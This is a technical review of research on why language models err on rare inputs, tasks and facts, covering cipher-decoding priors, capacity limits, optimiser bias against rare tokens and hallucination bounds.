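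One of the test messages asks, once decoded, whether some people are building "a bridge of their owl". In the cipher with a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, so that "bjy" fits "owl" only 20 times as well as it fits "own". Suppose also that "own" is 100 times as probable as "owl" at the end of such a sentence. If these are the only two candidates, the odds are

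$$\frac{P(\text{owl}\mid\text{bjy})}{P(\text{own}\mid\text{bjy})}=\frac{20}{1}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{5}$$

The correct answer gets one sixth of the probability and the wrong one gets five sixths. The experiments used a setting that makes a model give its most probable continuation, so this model would write "own" every time. GPT-4 did write "own" when it decoded this sentence.

Now suppose the message does say "own", and the evidence favours it by the same 20 to 1. The evidence and the prior agree, so the odds are 2,000 to 1 and the model is almost certain to be right. The same imperfect knowledge of the cipher therefore gives excellent results on ordinary sentences and poor results on odd ones. A tester who used only ordinary sentences could easily conclude that the model had mastered the cipher.

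Favouring the common answer is often sensible. If most messages are ordinary sentences and the evidence is as weak as in this example, "own" will be right five times out of six. Readers do much the same when they guess a smudged word in a letter.

In the cipher, though, every letter is legible. "Own" can only become "bja", so the probability of seeing "bjy" if the answer were "own" is zero, and multiplying it by any prior still gives zero. The prior should therefore make no difference in a deterministic task, where each input has exactly one correct output. In practice it does, because a model learns its likelihoods from examples and seldom gets them exactly right. The prior matters less as those estimates improve. If the evidence favoured "owl", the correct answer, by 200 to 1, "owl" would get two thirds of the probability, and at 2,000 to 1 it would get 95%.

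McCoy and colleagues drew three predictions from this analysis:

- Models should do better when the correct answer is probable text, because the prior then supports it.
- They should do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, because fewer examples leave the likelihoods less accurate.
- They should sometimes do better on probable inputs, but this effect should be weaker.

The claim is only that a model's behaviour should resemble that of a system that multiplies a prior by a likelihood, not that the model itself stores and multiplies them. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, explain this distinction using the neuroscientist David Marr's scheme, which separates the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. A Bayesian analysis addresses the problem. They argue that it is useful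 even for a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, because departures from the ideal show where researchers need to examine the procedure.

### Probable and improbable answers

*Embers of Autoregression* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding ciphers, reversing the order of words, translating into and out of Pig Latin (a children's word game), forming acronyms, counting, sorting and arithmetic. Most of these tasks have a simple procedure that works equally well whatever the words are. The researchers chose tasks on which the models would make some mistakes, because a model that is always right has the same accuracy on easy and hard cases.

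For the tasks that use sentences, they took 100 sentences from Global Voices, a news site, as the probable set. To make a less probable set, they replaced some words with unlikely but grammatical ones that had the same number of letters and tokens. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled all but the first and last words of these less probable sentences to make the improbable set, which includes "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The last two sets contain the same words, so word frequency can't explain a difference in accuracy between them, which makes this test quite different from the Edinburgh group's verb counts.

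The table gives GPT-4's accuracy, in percent, when the correct answer was probable and when it was improbable.

| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51 | 13 |
| Reversing the order of words | 97 | 53 |
| Decoding Pig Latin | 83 | 28 |
| Moving misplaced articles ("a", "the") | 83 | 2 |
| Forming an acronym from first letters | 76 | 67 |

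Scoring whole sentences exaggerates some of these gaps, because one wrong word makes the whole answer wrong. If errors were independent in a ten-word sentence, a score of 51% would mean that about 93% of the words were right, and a score of 13% would mean about 82%. In the article task, the inputs and outputs are nearly the same text, so a statistical test couldn't separate their effects, although further experiments suggested that the output was responsible. The acronym task has the tightest controls, since every answer is a real word of seven letters and two tokens. It also has the smallest gap for GPT-4, at 9 points, though GPT-3.5 fell from 39% to 18%.

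Counting gives a simple example without sentences. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% when there were 29. People write "30" much more often than "29", whereas the list of 29 should have been slightly easier if length were the main difficulty. When GPT-4 counted words, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with how often the correct number appears in web text and 0.70 with the number's size.

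The best evidence comes from a test of a prediction about which wrong answer the models would give. McCoy and colleagues replaced one word in each probable sentence with a similar word that was grammatical but implausible, such as "owl" in place of "own". Both models produced the original, plausible sentence more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed" and "otters" as "others". Although many theories predict that odd sentences will be harder, few predict that the models will produce the more plausible sentence instead.

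Errors on rarer ciphers fit the analysis too. GPT-4's answers differed from the correct sentence by an average of 3.4 single-character edits with a shift of 13, and 68.4 with a shift of 10. With the shift of 10, the answers were often famous lines unrelated to the message. In one case, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a university professor as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". If a model can extract almost nothing from the cipher, the likelihood is about the same for every answer, so the model's choice depends almost entirely on the prior.

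Other errors show that the prior can't just be general frequency. With a shift of two, GPT-4 decoded "decision" as "decryption" and "political climate" as "programming language". "Decryption" is much rarer than "decision", but the instructions were about ciphers, which made related words more probable. A model's expectations depend on everything in the prompt, so predicting which answer it will favour from frequency in general text will sometimes give the wrong result.

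### Common and rare versions of a task

To test the effect of task frequency, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that need similar steps. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages in which each letter had been shifted one place along the alphabet and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. A shift of one is the obvious example for explaining such ciphers, and Julius Caesar used a shift of three. GPT-4 correctly sorted 80% of word lists into alphabetical order and 32% into reverse alphabetical order. It formed acronyms correctly 76% of the time when using the first letter of each word and 3% of the time when using the second.

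Two of the comparisons have particularly useful controls. GPT-4 sorted numbers into ascending and descending order almost equally well (82% and 80%), and web pages mention those two orders with similar frequency, which suggests that reverse order isn't harder in itself. For the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula and its rare counterpart, the researchers ran a version in which both tasks had the same correct answers, so the probability of the answers couldn't explain the difference. GPT-4 scored 44% on the common formula and zero on the rare one.

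GPT-4's accuracy on shift ciphers doesn't perfectly match how common each shift is. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the C4 web pages, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three. "Embers of Autoregression" suggests that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mixture of documents from C4, with more explanations of ciphers and fewer forum posts. That is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it.

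*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Across five tasks and five models, output probability had a significant effect in all but two cases: Claude 3 forming acronyms, and Gemini decoding ciphers, where it scored zero. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned something closer to the general procedure, but its accuracy still rose sharply at a shift of 13.

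Output probability gives a more distinctive test of the theory than task frequency, because its effect appears even when the task stays the same and only the answer changes. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that almost any system that learns from statistics would probably do better on tasks it has seen more often. An effect of task frequency is therefore weak evidence for the role of text prediction in particular, and it would also appear if models had learned too little about rare tasks.

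### Why the answer matters more than the input

Rare inputs and rare answers cause trouble for different reasons. A rare input causes trouble mainly when the task depends on something the model could only have learned from that input. For example, a model that has learned to reverse a list can reverse a list of unfamiliar words. The prior on answers, by contrast, affects the output whenever the model is uncertain, and neural networks are seldom completely certain.

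In most of the tests, the probability of the input had little effect. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of probable sentences and 11% of improbable ones using a shift of 13, but input probability had no significant effect on its accuracy at reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms. In the counting tests, the effects were mostly tiny and went in both directions.

Birthdays were the exception, as the theory predicts. GPT-4 gave the correct birth date for 99% of the public figures mentioned most often on web pages and 23% of those mentioned least often. A date of birth can't be worked out from a name, so it must have appeared in the model's training data. Razeghi and colleagues found that models were better at arithmetic with common numbers. This may have a similar cause, if a model recalls some products instead of calculating them.

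McCoy and colleagues also compared a task with its own reverse. The alphabet has 26 letters, so shifting each letter by 13 places twice restores the original text. Encoding and decoding are therefore the same operation, except that encoding starts with English and decoding produces it. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences correctly but encoded only 21%, which suggests that the input does not matter more than the output.

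Part of that gap may instead arise because gibberish tends to break into more tokens than English does, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake when writing it. Reversing a sentence avoids most of this problem because the input and the answer contain the same words. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was a normal sentence and 86% when the answer was backwards. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 74% and 46%. GPT-4's difference is smaller than it was with the cipher, but both models still did better when the answer was a normal sentence.

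### The comparison with people

People's expectations also affect how they read a sentence. When they see "The mother gave the candle the daughter", many take it to mean that the daughter received the candle. *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation* (Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi, 2013) explains such readings with the same rule as the cipher example. Speakers make slips and listeners mishear, so a sensible listener weighs the words they heard against what the speaker was likely to mean.

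If that is right, people should rely more on their expectations when the evidence gets worse. *Mishearing as a Side Effect of Rational Language Comprehension in Noise* reports that with more background noise, listeners more often said they had heard a word that fitted the sentence instead of the word that was played. GPT-4's errors look similar, since it made small slips on a familiar cipher but produced Shakespeare on an unfamiliar one. But similar errors may have different causes. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* describes a continuing dispute over whether readers misunderstand sentences like the one about the candle, or understand them but make a mistake when answering the experimenter's question.

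McCoy and colleagues did not test people, but they expected people to show the same tendencies more weakly, because a person can work through a cipher letter by letter whatever the message says. Still, they thought people might also decode "owl" as "own".

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared models and people directly on a different kind of task. They gave 433 short questions about everyday situations to 46 models and 142 people, with each person answering 55. In one question, soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the respondent chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The right answer is colder, since the soup isn't on the stove. People and models usually got this wrong, though both did well when the soup was on the stove.

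People answered 71% of the questions correctly. The researchers grouped the questions into 22 sets by subject and format, and compared human accuracy on each set with how strongly a model preferred the right answer. For Gemma 4 12B, the open model from Google that matched people best, the correlation was 0.89. Agreement on individual questions within a set was only moderate. People in a second group who missed a question tended to miss it again when they were asked it later, so carelessness doesn't explain the human errors.

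Small changes that should not have mattered had large effects. When the liquid on the table was coffee, 79% of people correctly said it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

Studdiford and Lupyan then checked whether common wording could explain why the same questions were hard for people and models. They measured how ordinary each question's text was by the average probability of each word given the two before it, and by the improbability of the text according to GPT-2, an older and smaller model. Without controls for these measures, an increase of one standard deviation in a model's preference for the right answer went with a rise of 5.0 percentage points in human accuracy in the reference category. With the controls, the rise was 4.9 points, so the frequency of the wording explains almost none of the overlap.

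This doesn't rule out the Princeton explanation. Both controls measure input probability, or how ordinary the question is, which McCoy and colleagues expected to matter little. How expected each answer is in that scene is more relevant. When a text mentions soup and someone turning on a stove, the soup nearly always gets warmer. People could learn to expect this from experience and models from text, and neither control would remove that shared expectation. A better test would measure how often each outcome follows such a scene in the training text.

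The researchers also examined the models' attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another. Some heads responded mainly to details that should not matter, such as whether the object north of Ali was a painting or a mountain. Others responded to the relation itself, such as north or south. Switching off the heads that tracked irrelevant details made the models much less like people, while switching off the heads that tracked the relation had less effect. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. They ran this test only on the models, so their evidence about people is indirect.

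The best models' errors also resembled human errors less closely. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 87%, both well above the human average. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote longer reasoning on questions that people found harder. So learning from human text does not make humanlike errors unavoidable.

### Whether a good bet excuses a wrong answer

Guessing the more common answer works on average, but it gives the wrong answer when the message really does say "owl". Similarly, if a pharmacist asks a model to copy out a prescription for a rare drug, the model may write the name of a common drug with a similar spelling. That is an error even though most prescriptions are for the common drug. The prompt contained the right name, so a system that could read it accurately would have had no reason to guess.

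McCoy and colleagues set out to explain the errors, and they advise caution about using models for rare tasks or for answers that are improbable text. Their analysis implies that the model's reading of the prompt should be improved, since relying on the prior is sensible when that reading is poor. Decoding a message letter by letter should help, as should running a program to decode it, because both give the model clearer evidence about the answer. When the researchers had GPT-4 decode ciphers step by step, its accuracy rose substantially, but it still did better on common shifts and probable sentences. They later found traces of the same pattern in o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering.

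They also say they claim only that some cases are harder than others for models, never that models can't do them. Perfect scores under some other method would not refute this, and they hold that any setting with the predicted gap supports it. A claim this loose is too easy to confirm. The Bayesian analysis makes two riskier predictions. Wrong answers should be more probable text than the right ones, and the gap should shrink as a model gets better at reading the prompt. The "owl" test supports the first. Testing the second would require a measure of how accurately a model reads the prompt that doesn't depend on its final answers.

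Calling the behaviour rational also implies that a model relies on the prior only as much as its uncertainty warrants. But GPT-4 gave little sign of uncertainty about answers it got wrong. McCoy and colleagues collected 15 of its wrong answers on counting, moving articles and decoding a rare cipher, then asked it to rate how hard each question had been on a scale from 1 to 10. It answered 1 every time. Fifteen cases are few, and a model's internal probabilities may reflect its uncertainty better than its written answers do, but a user who sees only the text would have had no warning that the answer was a guess.

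## The view that rare cases fail because too little was learned about them

Some researchers think a model fails on a rare case because it learned too little about that case in training. McCoy and colleagues attribute the poor decoding of rare ciphers to a shortage of examples, and other researchers have studied that shortage in its own right. A model that decoded every cipher perfectly would never need to guess based on what is common. Rare items produce few updates to the model's parameters, and later updates from common items can undo them. Some training methods also make the model assign a rare word a probability below its true frequency. If this view is right, more examples, larger models or better training methods should fix the failures without changing how the model reasons.

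### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues gave early evidence in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For a question such as where the poet Dante was born, they counted the pretraining documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when around ten such documents existed, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

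The count is a rough measure, since a hand check of 300 documents found that 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Still, how often the two names appear together matters more than how often either one appears. Among questions whose two names appeared together fewer than five times, the number of documents mentioning just one of them no longer correlated with accuracy.

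People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder, although these people had the relevant text in front of them. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those that had had few, because the original model had seldom answered those correctly either.

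They doubted that larger models or more training text would solve the problem. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extrapolating this trend suggested that a model would need roughly a quadrillion parameters, over 5,000 times as many as BLOOM, to do well. More text also seemed unlikely to help much, because the big public collections cover much the same facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) has since combined model size and topic frequency in one formula for predicting recall.

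### Why common tasks crowd out rare ones

Ten documents would be plenty for a person to learn where Dante was born. Huang and colleagues offer a reason why a few examples may not be enough for a model, which they first worked out on small artificial networks that learn many simple prediction tasks at once. Each task has several features, meaning patterns that the network must represent in order to predict well. They define the usefulness of a feature as

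$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of training examples that belong to task *k*, and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is how much the task's *j*-th feature reduces the error on that task. They proved that the best network with *N* neurons keeps the *N* most useful features and drops the rest.

Suppose one task supplies 95% of the examples and another supplies 5%, and that in both tasks the features have values of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's features have a usefulness of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while the rare task's best feature has 0.05. A network with four neurons uses all four for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one, although a single neuron would capture the most important part of it. A fifth neuron would go to the rare task. More training doesn't help a network that is too small, since it already has the best arrangement for its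 size. In the experiments, training up to ten times longer brought no improvement.

Frequency is only one factor in the product, so it does not determine the order of learning by itself. In one set of experiments, researchers made the most common task the simplest and the rarest the most complex. A complex task has more features that matter, and networks learned the rarest task's third feature before some of the finer features of more common tasks. By the same reasoning, a network may learn a rare task before a more common one if the common one is more complex.

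The ranking describes where training ends up. To show how a network loses what it has learned along the way, Huang and colleagues consider one neuron and two unrelated tasks. Each example of the rare task turns the neuron slightly towards that task, and each example of the common task turns it part of the way back. After *G* common examples in a row, with a step size of $\eta$, the fraction of the rare task's gain that remains is about

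$$(1-2\eta)^G\approx e^{-2\eta G}$$

With a step size of 0.01, the neuron keeps 82% of the gain after 10 common examples, 13% after 100 and almost nothing after 500, so learning has to start again when the next rare example arrives.

A larger network avoids this loop because updates come from errors. Once it has enough neurons to do the common tasks well, those tasks produce little error and therefore only weak updates, so what the network has learned about the rare task survives until the next example of that task.

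To separate forgetting from a shortage of examples, the researchers kept the total number of examples the same but withheld the rare task for a stretch of training, 1,280 steps in one setting, and then supplied all the missing examples in one batch. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch and forgot it before the next, while wide networks retained more and built on it.

### Invented tasks in real language models

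Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in OLMo language models with about 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks. For each task, they picked 100 tokens at random and gave each one a number from 0 to 99, which they never showed to the models.

In the comparison task, each example has two of these tokens followed by a third that shows whether the first number is smaller than the second. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" means true. In the addition task, the third token stands for the sum of the first two numbers, ignoring hundreds, so 70 and 45 give 15. Each task has 10,000 possible examples. The researchers used half for training and the rest for testing, so a model that only memorised its training examples would fail the test.

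The rates ranged from roughly 1,000 examples per batch of 1,024 text sequences to one example every ten batches. The lowest rate amounts to about 5,000 examples over a full run of about 50,000 batches.

This design is strong because the experimenters set the frequency. The same task appeared at every rate in otherwise identical training runs, so a difference in results between rates can't be due to rare tasks being harder.

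The larger models learned the comparison task at low rates where the smaller ones did not. Only the larger models learned to solve unseen addition problems, and only at the higher rates. Those that succeeded went through "grokking", in which a model first memorises its examples and much later starts to apply the general rule. Memorising helps a model to generalise here, because a model that forgets examples too quickly can't collect enough of them to find the rule.

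The researchers also varied the spacing of the examples. They inserted one example in every batch, or 10 examples every 10 batches, and did the same for 20, 50 and 100. The total number of examples was the same each time, but the model made more errors on the task when the gaps were longer. A developer who wants a model to learn something rare should therefore spread the examples out evenly, and adding examples may cost less than building a larger model.

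The evidence for the mechanism itself is more mixed. Each training step computes a gradient, which sets the direction and size of the change to each parameter. Huang and colleagues looked at the neurons that mattered most to the comparison task and measured how far the gradient from ordinary text overlapped with the direction that would improve the task, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The overlap was practically zero in the model with 1 billion parameters. In the model with 20 million, it averaged 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, and varied widely from batch to batch. So ordinary text disturbed the small model's relevant neurons much more. But a positive overlap moves a model towards the task, so these figures are better evidence of noise than of steady erasure.

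Two other points limit the account:

- The claim that a small model would never learn a rare task, however long it trained, rests on the artificial networks and on extending known scaling curves. The language-model runs stopped at 210 billion tokens.
- The ranking gives each neuron one feature. Real models may not obey that limit. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones* mentions a rival explanation from an MIT team, in which models store more concepts than they have dimensions.

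Huang and colleagues present their account as one part of why larger models do better, alongside what a model can represent and how efficiently it uses its data.

### How an optimiser can underrate rare words

Even a model with spare capacity may give rare words too little probability because of the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Developers train most language models with adaptive optimisers. The best known of these, Adam, also divides each change by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, shows that this division can keep the predicted probabilities of rare tokens below their true frequencies.

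Suppose a token appears once in 1,000 steps, with one token per step for simplicity. Suppose also that the model already gives it the correct probability of 0.001. Each token has a score, which the model converts into a probability.

1. On the 999 steps without the token, training pushes its score down by 0.001 each time, or 0.999 in all. On the one step with the token, training pushes the score up by 1 − 0.001, which is also 0.999.
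2. Plain gradient descent adds these pushes together. They cancel, so the probability stays where it should be.
3. Adam divides each push by a running average of the size of recent pushes. The average jumps when the token appears, which shrinks the upward push. It then decays during the long gap, so Adam divides the later downward pushes by smaller and smaller numbers.
4. The downward pushes now outweigh the upward one, and the probability sinks. As it sinks, each downward push gets weaker, while the upward push hardly changes. The two sides balance again at a fixed point below 0.001.

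A setting called $\beta_2$ controls how long the running average lasts. At 0.95 it covers about 20 steps, and at 0.999 about 1,000. For a token that appears regularly every *N* steps, where *N* is large, Kar derived the ratio of the final probability to the correct one:

$$\rho=\frac{\kappa}{2\,(e^{\kappa/2}-1)},\qquad \kappa=N(1-\beta_2)$$

A token that appears every 100 steps has a κ of 5 when $\beta_2$ is 0.95, and ends up with 22% of the probability it should have. When $\beta_2$ is 0.999, κ is 0.1 and the token ends up with 97.5%. The learning rate, which scales all the updates, cancels out of the formula, so lowering it leads to the same wrong value.

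Kar tested this on a small language model with artificial data whose true probabilities were known. The table covers tokens that appeared less than once every 20 batches on average. The last column measures how far the model's predictions as a whole were from the true probabilities, where zero is a perfect match.

| Optimiser | Mean log ratio of predicted to actual frequency | Equivalent share | Distance from true probabilities |
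|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | −0.22 | 80% | 0.094 |
| Adam, $\beta_2$ = 0.95 | −2.72 | 7% | 0.228 |
| Adam, $\beta_2$ = 0.999 | −0.06 | 94% | 0.159 |

Gradient descent has no bias in theory, so Kar attributes its measured −0.22 to unfinished training and treats smaller differences as undetectable. By that standard, Adam had a severe bias at 0.95 and no detectable bias at 0.999. The bias at 0.95 was also worse than the −1.60 that the theory predicted, because real tokens arrive irregularly and very long gaps do disproportionate harm. Even at 0.999, Adam fitted the true probabilities less well than gradient descent, so the bias against rare tokens can't be the only reason for its poorer fit.

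It is not yet known whether this matters in large models. When $\beta_2$ is 0.95, the bias becomes substantial for tokens that appear less than once every 20 batches. With batches of 4 million tokens, that is fewer than about 12 occurrences per billion tokens, or a Zipf frequency below about 1.1. The word "zipf" is more common than that, at 1.49. Ordinary rare words therefore probably escape substantial bias in large-scale pretraining, but fine-tuning with small batches exposes many more of them to it. Training only pushes down a vocabulary entry that never appears in the data, which is relevant to glitch tokens.

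The bias also affects only the words a model writes. It could make "owl" less likely as an answer, adding to the effect that McCoy and colleagues found, but it does not explain why a model would misjudge an inference between two rare verbs it only has to read.

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts never appear in a model's training data, and no optimiser can make up for that. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) worked out how many false statements to expect as a result. Their argument covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't infer from other facts. It excludes systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, because these follow from a rule.

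The argument uses a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing. In a large random sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once is an estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new.

Suppose a model's training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, with one each for 20 million people and eight each for 10 million better-known people. Birthdays stated only once make up 20% of the statements, so about 20% of further statements from the same sources would concern people whose birthdays the training text doesn't give. A model that imitates those sources will also write about such people about 20% of the time. It can only guess their birthdays, and will be right about once in 365 times.

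Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability, they show,

$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ s-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where *s* is the share of one-offs, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training statements and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration. In the birthday example, *s* is 20%, *E* is 364 and *N* is 100 million. The two middle terms come to about 0.5% and 1.5%, so the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time, less any miscalibration. With only a million statements and the same share of one-offs, the guarantee falls to about 8%.

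The share is a fraction of the statements, not of the people. In the example, two thirds of the people appear only once, but they account for a fifth of the statements. The error rate likewise gives more weight to people who appear in questions more often.

Several assumptions make the model's job easier than it really is, such as that the training text contains no errors and, in the original version, that each document states at most one fact. Relaxing these assumptions should generally lead to more mistakes. The original result also assumes that false statements far outnumber true ones, and its simplest form assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one of the bounds becomes uninformative when the training set is too large relative to the number of unseen statements.

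The most important assumption is calibration, which means that the model's probabilities match how often things really occur. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, because a miscalibrated model could reduce its training error just by rescaling its probabilities. Post-training may not preserve calibration, so the bound does not make false statements inevitable in finished products. A model could avoid them by answering "I don't know" whenever it was unsure. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) deliberately miscalibrates a model so that it puts more probability on facts it has learned well and makes fewer false statements.

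Models often guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Facts that appear only once in the training text are used to estimate how much is missing from it. The result doesn't imply that models get those facts wrong, and the bound would still hold for a model that had memorised all of them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes from this that simple counts from the training text can predict error rates, provided the model is well calibrated.

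Kalai and Vempala also found no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear several times, or about systematic facts. So the bound can't explain BLOOM's difficulty with facts found in ten documents, or GPT-4's failures on rare ciphers, which follow a rule. Limited capacity might explain them, and Kalai and Vempala suggest it as a possible reason models invent article titles.

### Asking for the fact alone

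If a model fails on a rare case because it learned too little, it should also fail when asked for the underlying fact alone. For example, a model that accepts "she decanted the whiskey, so she drank the whiskey" should be unable to explain what "decant" means. The other two accounts don't predict this. On the Edinburgh account, the model might explain the word perfectly and still judge the inference by frequency. On the Princeton account, it might know which letter each cipher letter stands for and still write "own" instead of "owl". GPT-4 decoded ciphers much better when it worked step by step, which suggests that it had some of the knowledge it had failed to use.

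Ignorance also doesn't explain why the errors lean toward common answers, such as the famous quotations that GPT-4 produced when decoding rare ciphers. It can explain why the model's evidence was weak, but explaining the preference for common answers requires something like McCoy and colleagues' prior.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction for facts on 13 models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the passage leading up to the fact and having it complete the sentence or answer a question. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking about it without the passage. They worded each question in two ways and asked it in both directions, from the band to the club and from the club to the band,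 and a model had to do well on all four versions.

The learning account fit small models well. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to store 23%. The strongest models stored nearly all of them. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning first, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

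Multiplying these percentages shows that Gemini 3 Pro had stored and could recall about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. If it had recalled the rare facts it had stored at the same rate as the popular ones, the 60% would have been about 80%. So missing knowledge accounts for only about 4 points of the 24-point gap. The forecast that models would need a quadrillion parameters also looks too pessimistic, although the two tests differ and the size of Gemini 3 Pro is not public.

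These facts may not be rare enough to test the learning account well. Wikipedia is a prominent source, so developers are likely to include even its little-visited pages in training, and a page with few readers can still have many copies. Facts from a single obituary or the minutes of a local meeting could give a very different result. The passage may also have helped a model guess some answers, though the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

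Calderon and colleagues' results also show that a model may know a fact even if it answers wrongly when simply asked for it, although a correct answer does show that it has the knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro answered wrongly for more than a third of the rare facts it had stored.

A weaker version of the learning account is still consistent with these results. A model that has seen a fact in only a few contexts may store it in a form that it can retrieve only in similar contexts. The failure would still result from rarity in the training text, but a larger model wouldn't necessarily fix it. In larger Gemma 3 models, a greater share of errors involved facts the model had stored but couldn't recall. Varied restatements of rare facts in the training text might help more, and so might letting the model reason before it answers. Reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 percentage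 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

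## Is the knowledge missing, or present and unused?

A model may correctly answer a direct question about a fact and then fail to use that fact when answering a longer question. For example, it might say that Albert Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics, then choose him when asked which physicist never won it. The learning account implies that this should seldom happen, while the Edinburgh and Princeton accounts imply that it should happen more often.

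### Keys and tasks

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong, Bai and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison describe how this could happen. They treat a language model as if it answered in two steps. It picks out a key, which is a feature of the prompt that suggests what kind of question this is. The key then calls up a task, meaning a way of answering. Several combinations compete, so the probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *z* is a sum over all of them:

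$$P(y\mid z)=\sum_{k,t}P(k,t\mid z)\,P(y\mid z;k,t)$$

The first term is the weight that the model gives to a combination of key *k* and task *t*, and the second is how likely that combination is to produce the answer. Before the prompt has any influence, the weight depends only on counts from the training text:

$$\pi(k,t)=\pi(k)\,\pi(t\mid k)$$

Here $\pi(k)$ is the key's share of all key occurrences, and $\pi(t\mid k)$ is the share of that key's occurrences that go with the task.

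Their best-known example spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the person who posted the question tried Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four said to walk. Hu and colleagues suggest that the short distance has the most influence on what the models retrieve, because training text often links short distances with walking.

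Suppose, for illustration, that the short distance makes up 90% of the occurrences of these two keys and the car wash 10%. Suppose also that the distance goes with choosing the easiest way to travel 80% of the time, and that the car wash goes with working out what the errand requires 60% of the time. The shortcut then has a prior of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the correct combination has a prior of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. With *s* for the shortcut and a star for the correct combination, the theorem is

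$$\frac{P(\text{walk}\mid z)}{P(\text{drive}\mid z)}\gtrsim\frac{\pi(k_s,t_s)}{\pi(k^*,t^*)}\times\frac{P(\text{walk}\mid z;k_s,t_s)}{P(\text{drive}\mid z;k^*,t^*)}$$

The first fraction is 0.72/0.06, or 12. If each combination nearly always produces its own answer, the other fraction is about 1, and the model is about 12 times as likely to say "walk" as "drive".

A model can also recall the relevant fact but perform the wrong task. Suppose a prompt asks which physicist did not formulate special relativity, Enrico Fermi or Einstein. Training text links special relativity to Einstein so strongly that the model may choose him despite the "not".

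### How much the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that once the prompt has introduced two candidates, nothing else in it changes their relative probability, so Bayes' rule has no evidence to weigh against the prior. The shortcut is by definition the more frequent combination, and the theorem also assumes that it predicts its answer at least as strongly as the correct combination predicts the right one. This leaves very little to prove beyond the claim that a model that can't use the evidence will give the more common answer.

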